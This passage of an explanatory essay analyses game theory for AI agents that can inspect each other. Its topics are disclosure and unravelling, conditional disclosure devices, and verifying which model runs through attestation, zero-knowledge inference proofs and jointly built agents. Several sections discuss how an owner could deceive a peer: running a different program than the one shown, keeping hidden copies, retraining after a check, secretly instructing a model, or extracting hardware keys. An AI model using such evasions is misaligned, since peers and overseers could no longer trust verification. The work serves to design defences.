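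The first is the agent's fallback position in bargaining. Suppose a buyer's agent values a dataset at 100 and makes one final offer. The seller's agent will accept anything at or above its minimum, which is what it could get elsewhere. The buyer knows only that this minimum is equally likely to be 30 or 60. An offer of 30 earns the buyer 70 half the time, or 35 on average, while an offer of 60 always earns it 40. So it offers 60, and a seller with a minimum of 30 makes a profit of 30. If the buyer could read the minimum, it would offer exactly that, and the seller would never make a profit. Opacity is therefore worth 15 to the seller on average, provided the buyer can't infer anything about the minimum from the seller's refusal to be read.

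Opacity can also prevent a deal. If the two possible minimums are 30 and 80, the buyer offers 30, because that gains it 35 on average, while offering 80 gains it a certain 20. A seller whose minimum is 80 then refuses, although both could have gained at a price between 80 and 100. If the buyer reads the minimum and keeps the whole gain, the seller still earns nothing. But if the buyer can commit to leaving the seller a fifth of the gain, the buyer averages 36 and the seller 9, so both do better than without a reading. The seller should demand this commitment before it lets the buyer read its minimum.

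The second kind of exposure reveals errors that a peer can exploit. Suppose a robot playing rock-paper-scissors chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A peer that knows this will always play paper, winning half the rounds and losing a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per round. A peer that can read the robot's internals can do this from the first round, while one without access might find the flaw only after watching many rounds. More generally, the white-box methods that help auditors find inputs on which a model fails also help adversaries find them.

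Finally, a peer that can read an agent may be able to copy it. If Bobble's code lets a rival build the same assistant, the rival can undercut Bobble, and the profit of 25 per customer will shrink. Alice may be honest and still leak the code. The trust game's payoffs don't include this cost, because it arises in Bobble's dealings with someone else. An owner can reduce it by letting peers analyse the agent without letting them take a copy.

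### Publishing a decision rule

An agent that deals with many peers needs a rule for which ones to accept. If the peers can read the rule, they may change whatever it measures without becoming better partners. This is an instance of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Fair Isaac keeps its exact credit-scoring formula secret partly for this reason.

*Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) examines when a firm gains by publishing its decision rule. In the model, a firm hires at a fixed wage and wants strong applicants, but it can't observe who is strong. It sees two features of each applicant. A *causal* feature, such as education, makes the applicant more productive and is easier for strong applicants to acquire than for weak ones. A *correlational* feature is merely more common among strong applicants,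 and anyone who knows that it counts can acquire it with almost no effort. While the rule is secret, applicants don't know which correlational feature the firm uses.

In a numerical example of the model, the wage is 10 and half the applicants are strong. A strong employee produces 12 and a weak one 2, and training adds 5 to either. Training costs strong applicants 4. Only strong applicants start with the correlational feature.

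Under a secret rule, the firm hires everyone with the correlational feature. It makes 2 on each strong applicant and hires no weak ones, for an average of 1 per applicant. Strong applicants don't train, because they will get the job anyway.

Once the firm publishes the rule, weak applicants copy the correlational feature, and it becomes useless. The firm then has to rely on training, and the result depends on what training costs weak applicants.

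| | Secret rule | Published rule, training costs weak applicants 12 | Published rule, training costs weak applicants 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trains | nobody | strong applicants | everyone |
| Firm's profit per applicant | 1 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Each strong applicant gets | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Each weak applicant gets | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The firm gains in both cases, even though it has lost a feature that identified strong applicants perfectly. If training costs weak applicants more than the wage, it separates them from strong applicants as well as the old feature did, and the firm's employees are now trained. If training is cheap for everyone, the firm can't tell the two groups apart but still gains if training adds more than 4 to what an employee produces. If training added only 3, the firm would make nothing under a published rule and should keep the rule secret.

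Wang and colleagues find two further conditions that favour publication. The first is that the correlational feature predicts strength well. The better it predicts while secret, the less reason strong applicants have to train, so the firm gains more by giving it up. The second is a larger share of strong applicants, if training costs are moderate and both groups train. With the numbers above and a training cost of 5 for weak applicants, the firm does better by publishing if more than three eighths of applicants are strong.

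Wang and colleagues report that applicants prefer secrecy in most cases where the firm prefers publication, though publication can benefit both sides if training is fairly cheap for everyone. In both published cases above, strong applicants earn less because they now have to pay for training.

These results come from a mathematical model with one causal feature and one correlational feature. A real firm may not know which of its features are causal, and publishing them can hurt the firm if it guesses wrong. The same distinction applies to programs that read each other's code. A program that accepts any peer whose code looks similar to its own relies on a correlational feature, since a defector can copy most of the code. DupocBot requires a proof that its peer will cooperate, which a peer can satisfy only by cooperating. Its owner can safely publish this rule as long as peers run the code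 they submit.

### Finding the answer in a payoff table

For a single encounter, a payoff table is often enough to tell whether an agent gains by being read. Suppose first that a peer is certain to read the agent, uses no resources to do so, and learns the agent's exact choice.

1. Find an equilibrium of the base game and note what each player gets.
2. For each choice the agent could make, find the reader's best reply.
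3. Among these pairs, find the one that is best for the agent, and note what each player gets there.
4. The agent gains by being read if its payoff in step 3 is higher than in step 1. The reader gains if the same is true of its own payoff.

Game theorists call the result of step 3 a pure-commitment equilibrium. Kovařík and colleagues prove that every equilibrium is of this kind if a subsidy makes the reader's net cost of inspection negative. The next table applies the rule to the games so far.

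| | Read player's payoff without and with a reading | Reader's payoff without and with a reading |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game with Bobble | 0, 25 | 0, 25 |
| Commitment game | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Key on one of ten servers | 0.8, -1 | -0.8, 1 |
| Joint project with a password | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |

The read player loses in the last two games, and in both it had relied on a random choice. Within the game itself, an agent can lose by having its choice read only if it needed that choice to be unpredictable. An agent that doesn't randomise in the base-game equilibrium can make the same choice when a peer reads it, and the peer will reply as before if it has only one best reply, so the agent does at least as well as without the reading.

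The rule covers choices but not private facts, such as a seller's minimum, and any loss from being copied must be subtracted separately. If the reader sees only probabilities, step 2 must cover every mixture of choices the agent could commit to. The reader may then refuse to pay for an inspection, as Alice did with Bob's robot. The rule also misses games in which only an intermediate fee helps. No known method is quick for every large game, but Kovařík and colleagues show that if the fee is low and the payoffs have no special pattern, such as ties, a computer can find every equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the table.

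A game with several equilibria is harder, because step 1 then has no single answer. Suppose two agents must use the same data format. The reader prefers format X and the read player prefers format Y.

| | Read player uses X | Read player uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reader uses X | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Reader uses Y | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Without a reading, there are three equilibria: both use X, both use Y, or each uses its own favourite with probability 2/3. In the third, they often fail to match and get only 2/3 each on average. With a reading, the read player chooses Y and the reader follows, so the reader gets 1 and the read player gets 2. The read player therefore never loses by being read, and it gains unless both would have used Y anyway.

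Whether the reader benefits from a reading depends on what it expects to happen without one. It loses 1 if both agents would have used X, and gains 1/3 if they would have randomised. The reader should therefore expect to benefit only if the randomised equilibrium is more than three times as likely as agreement on X. Kovařík and colleagues likewise conclude that in games of this type a subsidised inspection can be bad, neutral or good for the reader.

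The reader might try to avoid this by making itself readable and committing to X, but both agents get nothing if each commits to its own format before reading the other.

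## What a refusal to be inspected reveals

An agent may want to stay opaque to hide a key or its minimum price. But when it refuses a peer access, the peer knows it refused and may guess why. If peers always assume the worst, any agent with something good to show has to show it, so opacity can't last.

Economists first worked out what a refusal to disclose reveals for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. The standard sources are Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Milgrom describes a salesman whose commission rises with the amount he sells. He can conceal any data about his product but can't misreport it. If disclosure is free and the buyer can tell when he withholds something, the buyer assumes whatever he withholds is very unfavourable. The salesman then does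 best to disclose everything.

### From the best agents down to the worst

Suppose each agent has a quality between 0 and 1, such as the probability that it keeps its agreements. Qualities are spread evenly over that range, and each agent knows its own. A peer pays an agent an amount equal to the quality it expects the agent to have.

1. If no agent discloses, the peer pays all of them the average, 0.5. An agent of quality 0.9 would get 0.9 by letting the peer read it, so it discloses, and so does every other agent above 0.5.
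2. The agents that are still silent have an average quality of 0.25, so the peer pays them 0.25. Those between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by disclosing.
3. The average of the rest is 0.125, so the next group discloses, and so on. In the end only an agent of quality 0 has nothing to gain.

The peer and the agents can all work out where these rounds lead without going through them one at a time. In equilibrium, the peer treats any silent agent as having quality 0. Economists call this *unravelling*.

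The argument rests on five premises:

- An agent can stay silent but can't show the peer a false result.
- Disclosure costs the agent nothing.
- The peer knows that the agent is able to disclose.
- Every agent wants the peer to think its quality is higher.
- Nobody else reads the disclosure.

For ordinary sellers, the law supports the first premise. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* notes that the result requires antifraud statutes strong enough to keep sellers truthful. An AI agent would need technical evidence that the system it shows is the one that acts. The other four premises can fail even with such evidence.

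### Disclosure costs something

If disclosure costs *k*, an agent of quality *x* gets *x* − *k* by disclosing. If all agents below a threshold *t* stay silent, the peer pays them their average quality, *t*/2. An agent at the threshold must do equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so *t* − *k* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*k*. With a cost of 0.1, the lowest fifth of agents stay silent and the rest disclose.

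| Cost of disclosure | Agents stay silent below | Peer pays a silent agent | Average spending per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The less an agent loses by disclosing, the more a refusal lowers the peer's opinion of it. When that loss is 0.4, most agents refuse, and the peer still thinks fairly well of them.

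Most agents would prefer that disclosure were impossible. At a cost of 0.1, an agent of quality 0.5 pays to disclose and ends up with 0.4, but it would have received 0.5 if nobody could disclose. Only agents of quality above 0.6 are better off when disclosure is possible. Disclosure in this example only moves money between agents, so spending on it is wasted. It also creates value in the trust game, because Alice leaves without it.

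An old inspection may not be worth proving either. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models a seller who alone knows the age of its information about something that keeps changing. As the information gets older, further aging reduces its value less. So if certification costs anything, only sellers with fairly fresh information pay for it. By the same reasoning, an owner that last examined its agent many updates ago gains little by proving when it did so, and its silence may mean only that the examination is out of date.

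### The agent may have nothing to show

An agent may also stay silent because it is unable to disclose. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops if a peer can't tell whether an agent is unwilling or unable to disclose.

Suppose disclosure is free again, but a share *u* of agents can't disclose, whatever their quality. An agent that can disclose does so if its quality is above a threshold *t*, which equals what the peer pays a silent agent. That payment is the average quality of all silent agents, both those that can't disclose and those that can but fall below *t*. Setting this average equal to *t* gives *t* = √*u*/(1 + √*u*).

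| Agents that can't disclose | Able agents stay silent below | Silent agents in total | Share of silent agents that could have disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |

A few agents that can't disclose their internals give many more that could an excuse to stay silent. If 1% of agents are unable to disclose, nine out of ten silent agents are hiding something, but if half are unable, most silent agents are silent because they can't disclose.

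Agents built on large neural networks are closer to the second case, because even the owner may not know what such an agent will do. But the owner's ignorance may be partly a choice. Lecture notes from the Kellogg School of Management show that when disclosure is voluntary, a seller gains by finding out the quality of its product, because it can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. So an owner that claims not to have inspected its agent may be hiding a bad result.

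Partial records create the same difficulty. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) studies a trader who can leave off the beginning of a trading record. Investors don't know how long the full record is, so a trader with bad early returns can pass as one who started later. An agent could likewise show a peer its recent logs and claim that it kept no earlier ones, and the peer could be sceptical about the missing logs only if it knew they existed.

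*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) combines both obstacles in one model, in which the cost of disclosure varies at random and need not be money. Unravelling, Dye's model and the fixed-cost model are all special cases. The model describes a peer's situation more realistically, since a peer rarely knows a particular agent's disclosure cost.

### More than one reader

A disclosure that helps with one peer can hurt with another. Suppose a buyer's agent wants to borrow money for a dataset that it values at 100. It wants the lender, but not the seller, to know this figure. If both will read whatever it publishes, its silence is ambiguous, because it could be hiding a low figure that would put off the lender or a high one that would lead the seller to raise the price.

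Current language models are poor at a related task, the Chameleon game, in which every player except one, the chameleon, knows a secret word. The others try to identify the chameleon from the players' responses without giving the word away. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) tested language models, including GPT-5, on this game. The players who knew the word identified the chameleon more often than the 25% expected if their responses gave nothing away, but in almost all pairings they won less than 6% of games because they had revealed too much. The experiment did not involve access to the models' internals, but a model that misjudges its own hints might also misjudge what else a disclosure reveals.

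Disclosure in human markets doesn't always follow the predicted order. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) cites a study by Luca and Smith which found that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Another study found that the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings. A peer that assumes the worst about every silent party would therefore misjudge some of the best ones.

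### Showing one thing shows everything

The remaining premise, that a better agent always wants a peer to know more about it, fails when the peer can use what it learns against the agent. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) considers games in which the sender doesn't want the receiver to know everything, for instance because the receiver would then offer terms that leave the sender no gain. In these games, the sender can end up worse off than if it had no evidence to disclose.

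This problem is severe for internals because disclosing code to prove one thing usually reveals others. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 2 is either weak or strong, and country 1 doesn't know which. Country 1 offers a share of the territory, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who measured its strength would find the weak point too.

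The following numbers are illustrative. The territory is worth 1, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 wins a war with probability 0.3 if it is weak and 0.6 if it is strong, so war is worth 0.2 to a weak country 2 and 0.5 to a strong one. Country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that country 2 is strong.

If country 1 offers 0.5, both types accept and it keeps 0.5. If it offers 0.2, a weak country 2 accepts and a strong one fights. Country 1 then gets 0.8 four times out of five and 0.3 otherwise, or 0.7 on average. So it offers 0.2, and there is a war whenever country 2 is strong. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, gives the general condition. Country 1 makes the low offer when the chance of a strong opponent is below (*p*ₛ − *p*ᵥ)/(*p*ₛ − *p*ᵥ + *c*₁ + *c*₂), where *p*ₛ and *p*ᵥ are the strong and weak types'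 chances of winning and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two countries' costs of war. In this example the limit is 60%, well above the 20% chance that country 2 is strong.

Without the weak point, a strong country 2 could safely admit the inspectors. Country 1 would then offer country 2 0.5, the same as country 2 gets from war, and would itself get 0.5 instead of 0.3. A country that refused inspection would reveal that it was weak, as in the unravelling argument.

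Now suppose that a surprise attack on the weak point raises country 1's payoff by 0.05 and lowers country 2's by 0.15, while an attack on the wrong place lowers country 1's by 0.1. Country 1 won't attack if it has to guess. If it knows the place, it will attack whatever else happens, and a strong country 2 that admits the inspectors ends up with 0.35. A strong country 2 therefore refuses, and so does a weak one. Country 1 can't infer country 2's strength from the refusal, and the two sides fight a war that both would have avoided if country 2 could have shown its strength without revealing the weak point.

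The earlier version cites a condition that helps to explain the failure. Unravelling is guaranteed if there is no cycle of types in which each wants to pass as the next. There is no such cycle when types differ only in quality between 0 and 1, because each type wants to pass only as a better one. But a country whose weak point is in the north wants to pass as one whose weak point is in the south, and vice versa, so neither type gains by disclosing first.

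### Disclosing on condition

DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy lets a player disclose its private information, called its *type*, only to a peer that has committed not to abuse what it learns. Each player submits a *device* that examines the other players' devices, then decides who will learn the player's type and chooses a move in the base game. A device can withhold the type but can't report a false one.

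In the example, country 2's device admits the inspectors only if country 1's device concedes 0.6 to a strong opponent and never attacks the weak point. Country 1 gains by submitting such a device, since it gets 0.4 from the deal and only 0.3 from war.

| | Strong country 2 gets | Country 1 gets |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure, so war | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Disclosure without conditions | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Disclosure on condition | 0.6 | 0.4 |

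Country 1 would do best if country 2 disclosed without conditions, but country 2 would refuse. By making its commitment, country 1 gives up an attack that it would never have had the information to carry out.

A weak country 2 would like the strong type's 0.6, but inspection would reveal that it is weak. This is an advance on a 2013 result by Françoise Forges, in which players could make conditional commitments but could not verify each other's types, so no deal could work if a player would gain by lying about its type.

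DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for these games. An outcome is an equilibrium outcome exactly if the players can reach it by some joint plan based on their true types, and if each player expects at least what it would get if the others did their worst to it while keeping their own types secret. This includes outcomes that are *efficient*, meaning that no alternative would be better for one player without being worse for another. The proof has the same structure as the one for CliqueBot:

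1. Every player submits a device that discloses its type to any player with the prescribed device. It plays its part of the agreed plan if everyone has the prescribed device, and otherwise joins in punishing the player who doesn't.
2. If everyone submits the prescribed device, everyone learns the true types and can carry out the plan.
3. A player who switches to another device learns nothing and gets the punishment. By assumption, that is no better than the plan, so it has no reason to switch.

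An efficient outcome is therefore possible, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the players will reach it or that both will benefit from it. DiGiovanni and Clifton's division gives each type a share equal to its chance of winning. With the numbers above, a weak country 2 would get 0.3 instead of 0.2, and country 1 would average 0.64, less than the 0.7 it gets with no disclosure. The deal is still an equilibrium because country 1 would get only 0.54 if country 2 fought it in every case. Under a deal that keeps the weak type at 0.2, country 1 would average 0.72.

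Conditional disclosure can also help players who have no weak point. In another of their examples, two firms bid for a good and both pay their bids, but only the higher bidder wins. Each firm's valuation *s* is private and evenly spread between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses, each bids *s*²/2, and the bids use up half of the good's value on average. With conditional disclosure, the firm with the higher valuation can win with a tiny bid while the other bids nothing, which raises a firm's expected payoff from *s*²/2 to almost *s*². If a third party collects the bids, this is collusion at that party's expense.

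### What conditional disclosure leaves unverified

Devices that recognise only each other's exact identity are brittle in the same way as CliqueBot. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore built a program that runs the other players' programs and checks whether they disclose and cooperate. To keep the programs from simulating each other endlessly, it discloses and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, using a random signal that all the programs share. This makes it slightly exploitable, but with an ε of 1%, an owner who submits a different program can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

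A peer has to read an agent's program to check its conditions, and reading it may already reveal the agent's private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the decision rule and the private information in separate modules, so that an agent can show only the first. They note that a neural network may not separate the two cleanly. As an alternative, they suggest a secure box in which copies of the agents read each other completely. The copies can send out only what the devices agreed to disclose, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send anything more.

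An agent that uses the box must trust the box instead of its peer. The box also doesn't show that the copy inside matches the agent outside, or that the agent outside will keep the commitment. The theorem assumes both. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither present AI systems nor human institutions have the transparency and commitment abilities the theorem requires, and they doubt that independently trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) likewise argues that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical and that different agents' commitment mechanisms may be incompatible.

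If a peer needs only one fact, a proof that reveals only that fact avoids much of the difficulty. If country 2 could prove its strength without exposing its weak point, it would not need a promise from country 1.

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* discusses why even highly capable agents might not disclose information. Making an agent more transparent takes time, during which it may fall behind its rivals. The relevant facts may also be so complex that a peer could learn them only through simulations that require a lot of computation. Clifton concludes that agents that don't disclose conditionally must be unable to, since an efficient equilibrium always exists when they can. This is too strong, because agents that can disclose conditionally may still settle on a worse equilibrium, as his own list of causes of conflict allows.

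### When silence counts against an agent

How much a peer should infer from a refusal depends mainly on how many honest agents would also refuse. Let *h* be the share of agents that are honest, and *a* the chance that an agent can disclose safely and easily, which is the same for honest and dishonest agents. If honest agents disclose whenever they can and dishonest ones never do, the chance that an agent that refuses is dishonest is (1 − *h*)/(1 − *ha*).

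Suppose that 90% of assistants like Bobble's are honest. Alice trusts an assistant if she puts the chance of defection below 20%.

| Chance that an agent can disclose | Chance that a silent agent is dishonest | Alice trusts it without a reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | yes |
| 50% | 18% | yes |
| 90% | 53% | no |
| 99% | 92% | no |

Alice should start turning away assistants that don't disclose their internals once more than about 56% of agents can. A refusal is no evidence against an assistant when no agent can disclose, but it becomes strong evidence once nearly all can. When few can, a peer that treats every refusal as proof of dishonesty will turn away many honest partners.

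*No news is good news* finds that the risk of litigation can make a market less suspicious of a silent firm. Similarly, if owners face serious punishment for hiding a known defect, a peer has less reason to assume that a silent owner knows of one.

A peer can also make a refusal more informative by removing the innocent reasons for it. It can pay for the inspection, keep the result from other readers, ask about only one property, and commit not to exploit anything else it learns. If the agent still refuses, bad intent becomes a more likely explanation. But the agent must be able to verify the peer's commitment, which it can't do if the peer is itself opaque. An opaque peer should therefore infer much less from a refusal.

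## Showing that the inspected system is the one that acts

An owner who shows a peer DupocBot but runs DefectBot gets 3 instead of 2. The same problem arises in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022) by Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni, which suggests that advanced agents could make their commitments credible by copying themselves and letting others inspect the copies. A reader asked how the others would know that they had received a true copy. The three conceded that, as far as they knew, no paper on open-source game theory (the study of programs that read each other) really deals with this. They had assumed that very capable agents might work it out. But such agents might also find new ways to deceive each other, and the three did not know whether deception or verification would win as agents became smarter.

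A peer that receives an agent's code has to know whether the agent runs that code, whether any other copy or program acts on the agent's behalf, and whether the agent will still run the same code later.

The evidence can be imperfect. As with translucent players and Alice's inspections, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of exposure is above 1/3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma or 5/6 in the trust game.

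### Inspecting the hardware or sharing it

A peer could try to physically measure which program an agent's processor is running, by attaching instruments to the chip and copying the contents of its memory. The peer wouldn't have to take anyone's word for the result, but the agent would have to let it handle the machine and see everything on it. This is also realistic only for an agent that fits on a simple processor, whereas large language models run on specialised chips in data centres, often on many at once.

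*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting on verifying AI development, describes monitoring a data centre from outside with sensors that record its power consumption. These measurements show only roughly what the chips are doing, so they protect trade secrets but can't establish which program is running. According to the summary, they are probably harder to manipulate, in some ways, than reports from hardware inside a hostile state's data centre.

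Alternatively, both agents can run on a third party's computers, which is Tennenholtz's shared machine in practice. The peers then don't have to show each other anything, but both have to trust the host, which can see everything unless the hardware prevents it. A third party can also leave the agent where it is and recompute a sample of its outputs from logged inputs. Ordinary models don't always give the same output twice, because adding the same numbers in a different order on a graphics processor (GPU) can change the result, but researchers have built a prototype that handles this. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that such checks work when the checker has the weights, the full context and the random seed. A peer dealing with a closed model normally has none of these.

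### Attestation by trusted hardware

*Attestation* replaces trust in a host with trust in a chip maker. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that isolates a program from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. It works as follows:

1. The hardware encrypts the program's memory with keys that the machine's operator never has.
2. At launch, it computes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
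3. It signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
4. The peer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it has inspected.

According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the peer then has evidence that the remote system started with the approved software on genuine hardware. The strength of this evidence depends on the hardware, whether the list of approved fingerprints is up to date, and how much the peer trusts the manufacturer.

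The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that attestation slows a model with 8 billion parameters by under 7% and one with 70 billion by almost nothing. It is less certain that attestation works at large scale. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported that the GPU versions did not yet support work spread over several chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), from August, describes a system that does, and that also encrypts the links between the chips. The workshop summary from May considered the technology generally unsuitable for large-scale use of the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

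The main weakness is physical attack, because the agent's owner usually has the chip in its own building and, according to the workshop summary, these systems offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Suppose extracting a signing key costs $1 million, and stealing from Alice gains Bobble $125,000 more than dealing with her honestly. The attack isn't worthwhile for Alice's savings alone, but if Bobble can use the same key against other customers, it makes a profit from the ninth theft onwards. Alice therefore has to consider the key's total value to Bobble, not only what she could lose.

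The peer also has to check what the attested program depends on. If the program fetches its instructions from another server, its fingerprint can be correct even though that server determines the decision. A genuine program may also contain a readable layer that doesn't drive its behaviour, and no fingerprint can reveal this.

### Proofs that a committed model produced an output

A cryptographic proof doesn't require trust in a chip maker. The owner first publishes a *cryptographic commitment* *C*, a short string that fixes the weights *W* without revealing them. With each reply *y*, the owner supplies a proof that it knows weights *W* that match *C* and satisfy *y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*), where *F* is the model's computation, *x* is the input and *r* is the random seed. If the proof is *zero-knowledge*, the peer learns that the statement is true and nothing else about *W*.

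Until recently such proofs were far too slow for large models. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint reporting 150 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for an 8-billion-parameter model on one processor core. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for an older system, zkLLM, on one complete run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's own method takes milliseconds because it checks only samples of the computation, but its proofs must include some of the model's weights.

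In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which it tested on Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active for each token). Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one GPU and about 17 seconds to check a proof. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the same model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for somewhat smaller models that can prove much longer texts.

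| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving speed on one GPU | about 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| What a proof covers | by default, one token | the whole reply |
| Weights stay hidden | yes | no, about 20,000 proofs would reveal them |

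FlashProve hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes might leak information about the weights. FlashProve also reaches its speed by proving 24 texts at once, which works out to nearly four minutes per batch. That is fast enough for a loan decision but too slow for agents that trade every second.

A larger difficulty is that both systems prove statements about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, while ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. So an honest agent that runs the ordinary version may be unable to prove that it did. It has to run the whole-number version instead, which is somewhat less accurate. In Solberg's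 tests with the 32-billion-parameter model, the two versions picked the same next token 86% of the time.

Song's system avoids this by accepting ordinary arithmetic within a tolerance and checking a random sample of the work. By default, it is almost certain to catch an owner only if the owner skips at least half of the computation or replaces at least half of the tokens. This may be enough against a company that secretly serves a cheaper model to save money. It is much too lax for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent can turn cooperation into defection by changing one word. FlashProve's default proof is better suited to this case, since the one token it checks could be the agent's move.

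The peer also has to know the model's input. A model with honest weights will still betray the peer if its owner secretly instructs it to. In FlashProve, the checker holds the input, so none of it is hidden. In Song's design, the owner commits to its hidden instructions along with the weights, which keeps the instructions secret but prevents the owner from changing them. The peer still has to find out whether they are harmless.

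### Proving a property of a private model

A peer may care less about which model it is dealing with than about how that model behaves. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, let an owner prove a test result while the weights stay private:

1. An auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model refuses harmful requests, and the range of scores it will accept.
2. The owner commits to the weights.
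3. Only then does the auditor choose the test inputs.
4. The owner runs the test and proves that the committed weights produced the score.

The order prevents the owner from adjusting the model to the test. Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover the model's main operations, not a complete proof.

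Trusted hardware can do the same job. The owner loads the model into the protected area, the test runs there, and only the signed score comes out. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes such attested results on performance, fairness and safety as an alternative to zero-knowledge proofs that needs less computation. The workshop summary mentions a version that also hides the auditor's questions from the owner.

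Bobble could use either method to give Alice evidence about its assistant without giving a rival the means to copy it. But however strong the cryptography, the evidence is still a black-box test result, so the assistant may behave differently when $100,000 is at stake. Alice needs a second proof, based on the same commitment, that the model handling her money is the one that passed the test.

### Building a new agent together

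Forum writers have proposed that two agents could avoid having to inspect each other's internals by building a new agent to act for both. The two would bargain over its design, build it where both can watch, and transfer their resources to it.

In a simple model from a forum exchange, a trusted service receives a program from each player and builds one machine for each different program. Each player can then hand its resources to a machine, which will make that player's move in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if both have handed their resources to its machine and defects otherwise. If both hand over their resources, each gets 2. A player that submits a different program or keeps its resources faces a machine that defects, and gets at most 0. Neither player gains by deviating, so this is an equilibrium.

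The logic is the same as CliqueBot's, but the players no longer have to verify each other's code, so their own internals can stay private. They know what the new agent runs because they watched it being built, and they can choose a simpler design than their own. An opaque agent can use the same idea on a smaller scale by handing a single decision to a legible delegate, a simple program that others can check.

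Critics object that the proposal only moves the problem, because each side must still understand the new agent well enough to trust it, and two agents with opposed goals may not agree on a design. Both objections are fair, but they concern understanding and bargaining rather than authenticity. The proposal does leave a different authenticity problem, since each side has to know that the other has really handed over everything.

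### Retraining and hidden copies

The table shows how well each answer works if the owner retrains its agent after the check or keeps a second copy running elsewhere.

| | If the owner retrains the agent | If a hidden copy exists elsewhere | What the peer sees of the agent's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | the result is out of date | missed | everything |
| Third-party host | the host can block the change | missed | nothing |
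| Attestation | the fingerprint changes if it covers the weights | missed | a fingerprint |
| Zero-knowledge proof of each reply | the new model can't produce a valid proof | missed | a commitment to the weights |
| Jointly built agent | neither side can change the new agent alone | missed, but the copy may lack resources | nothing of the old agents |

Attestation needs to be repeated because the standard kind measures software at launch. *EnclaveX* (2026) presents a system that also measures machine-learning programs while they run. But an agent that learns from experience can change its behaviour while its program stays the same, so the measurement must also cover what the agent has learned.

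Attestation and cryptographic proofs reveal a change but don't stop the owner from making one. Bobble can shut down the honest assistant tomorrow and start another. The check becomes a commitment only if the agent's power to act depends on passing it. *EnclaveX* releases passwords and other secrets to a program only after successful attestation. If Alice puts her savings in an account that opens only with such a secret, a retrained assistant can't access the money because its fingerprint is wrong. A bank could similarly require a valid proof with every payment order.

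This arrangement also works if Bobble runs many hidden copies of the assistant, because Alice doesn't need to know how many there are as long as none of them can open the account. But Bobble must not be able to extract the secret, and the approved program must not take orders from the other copies.

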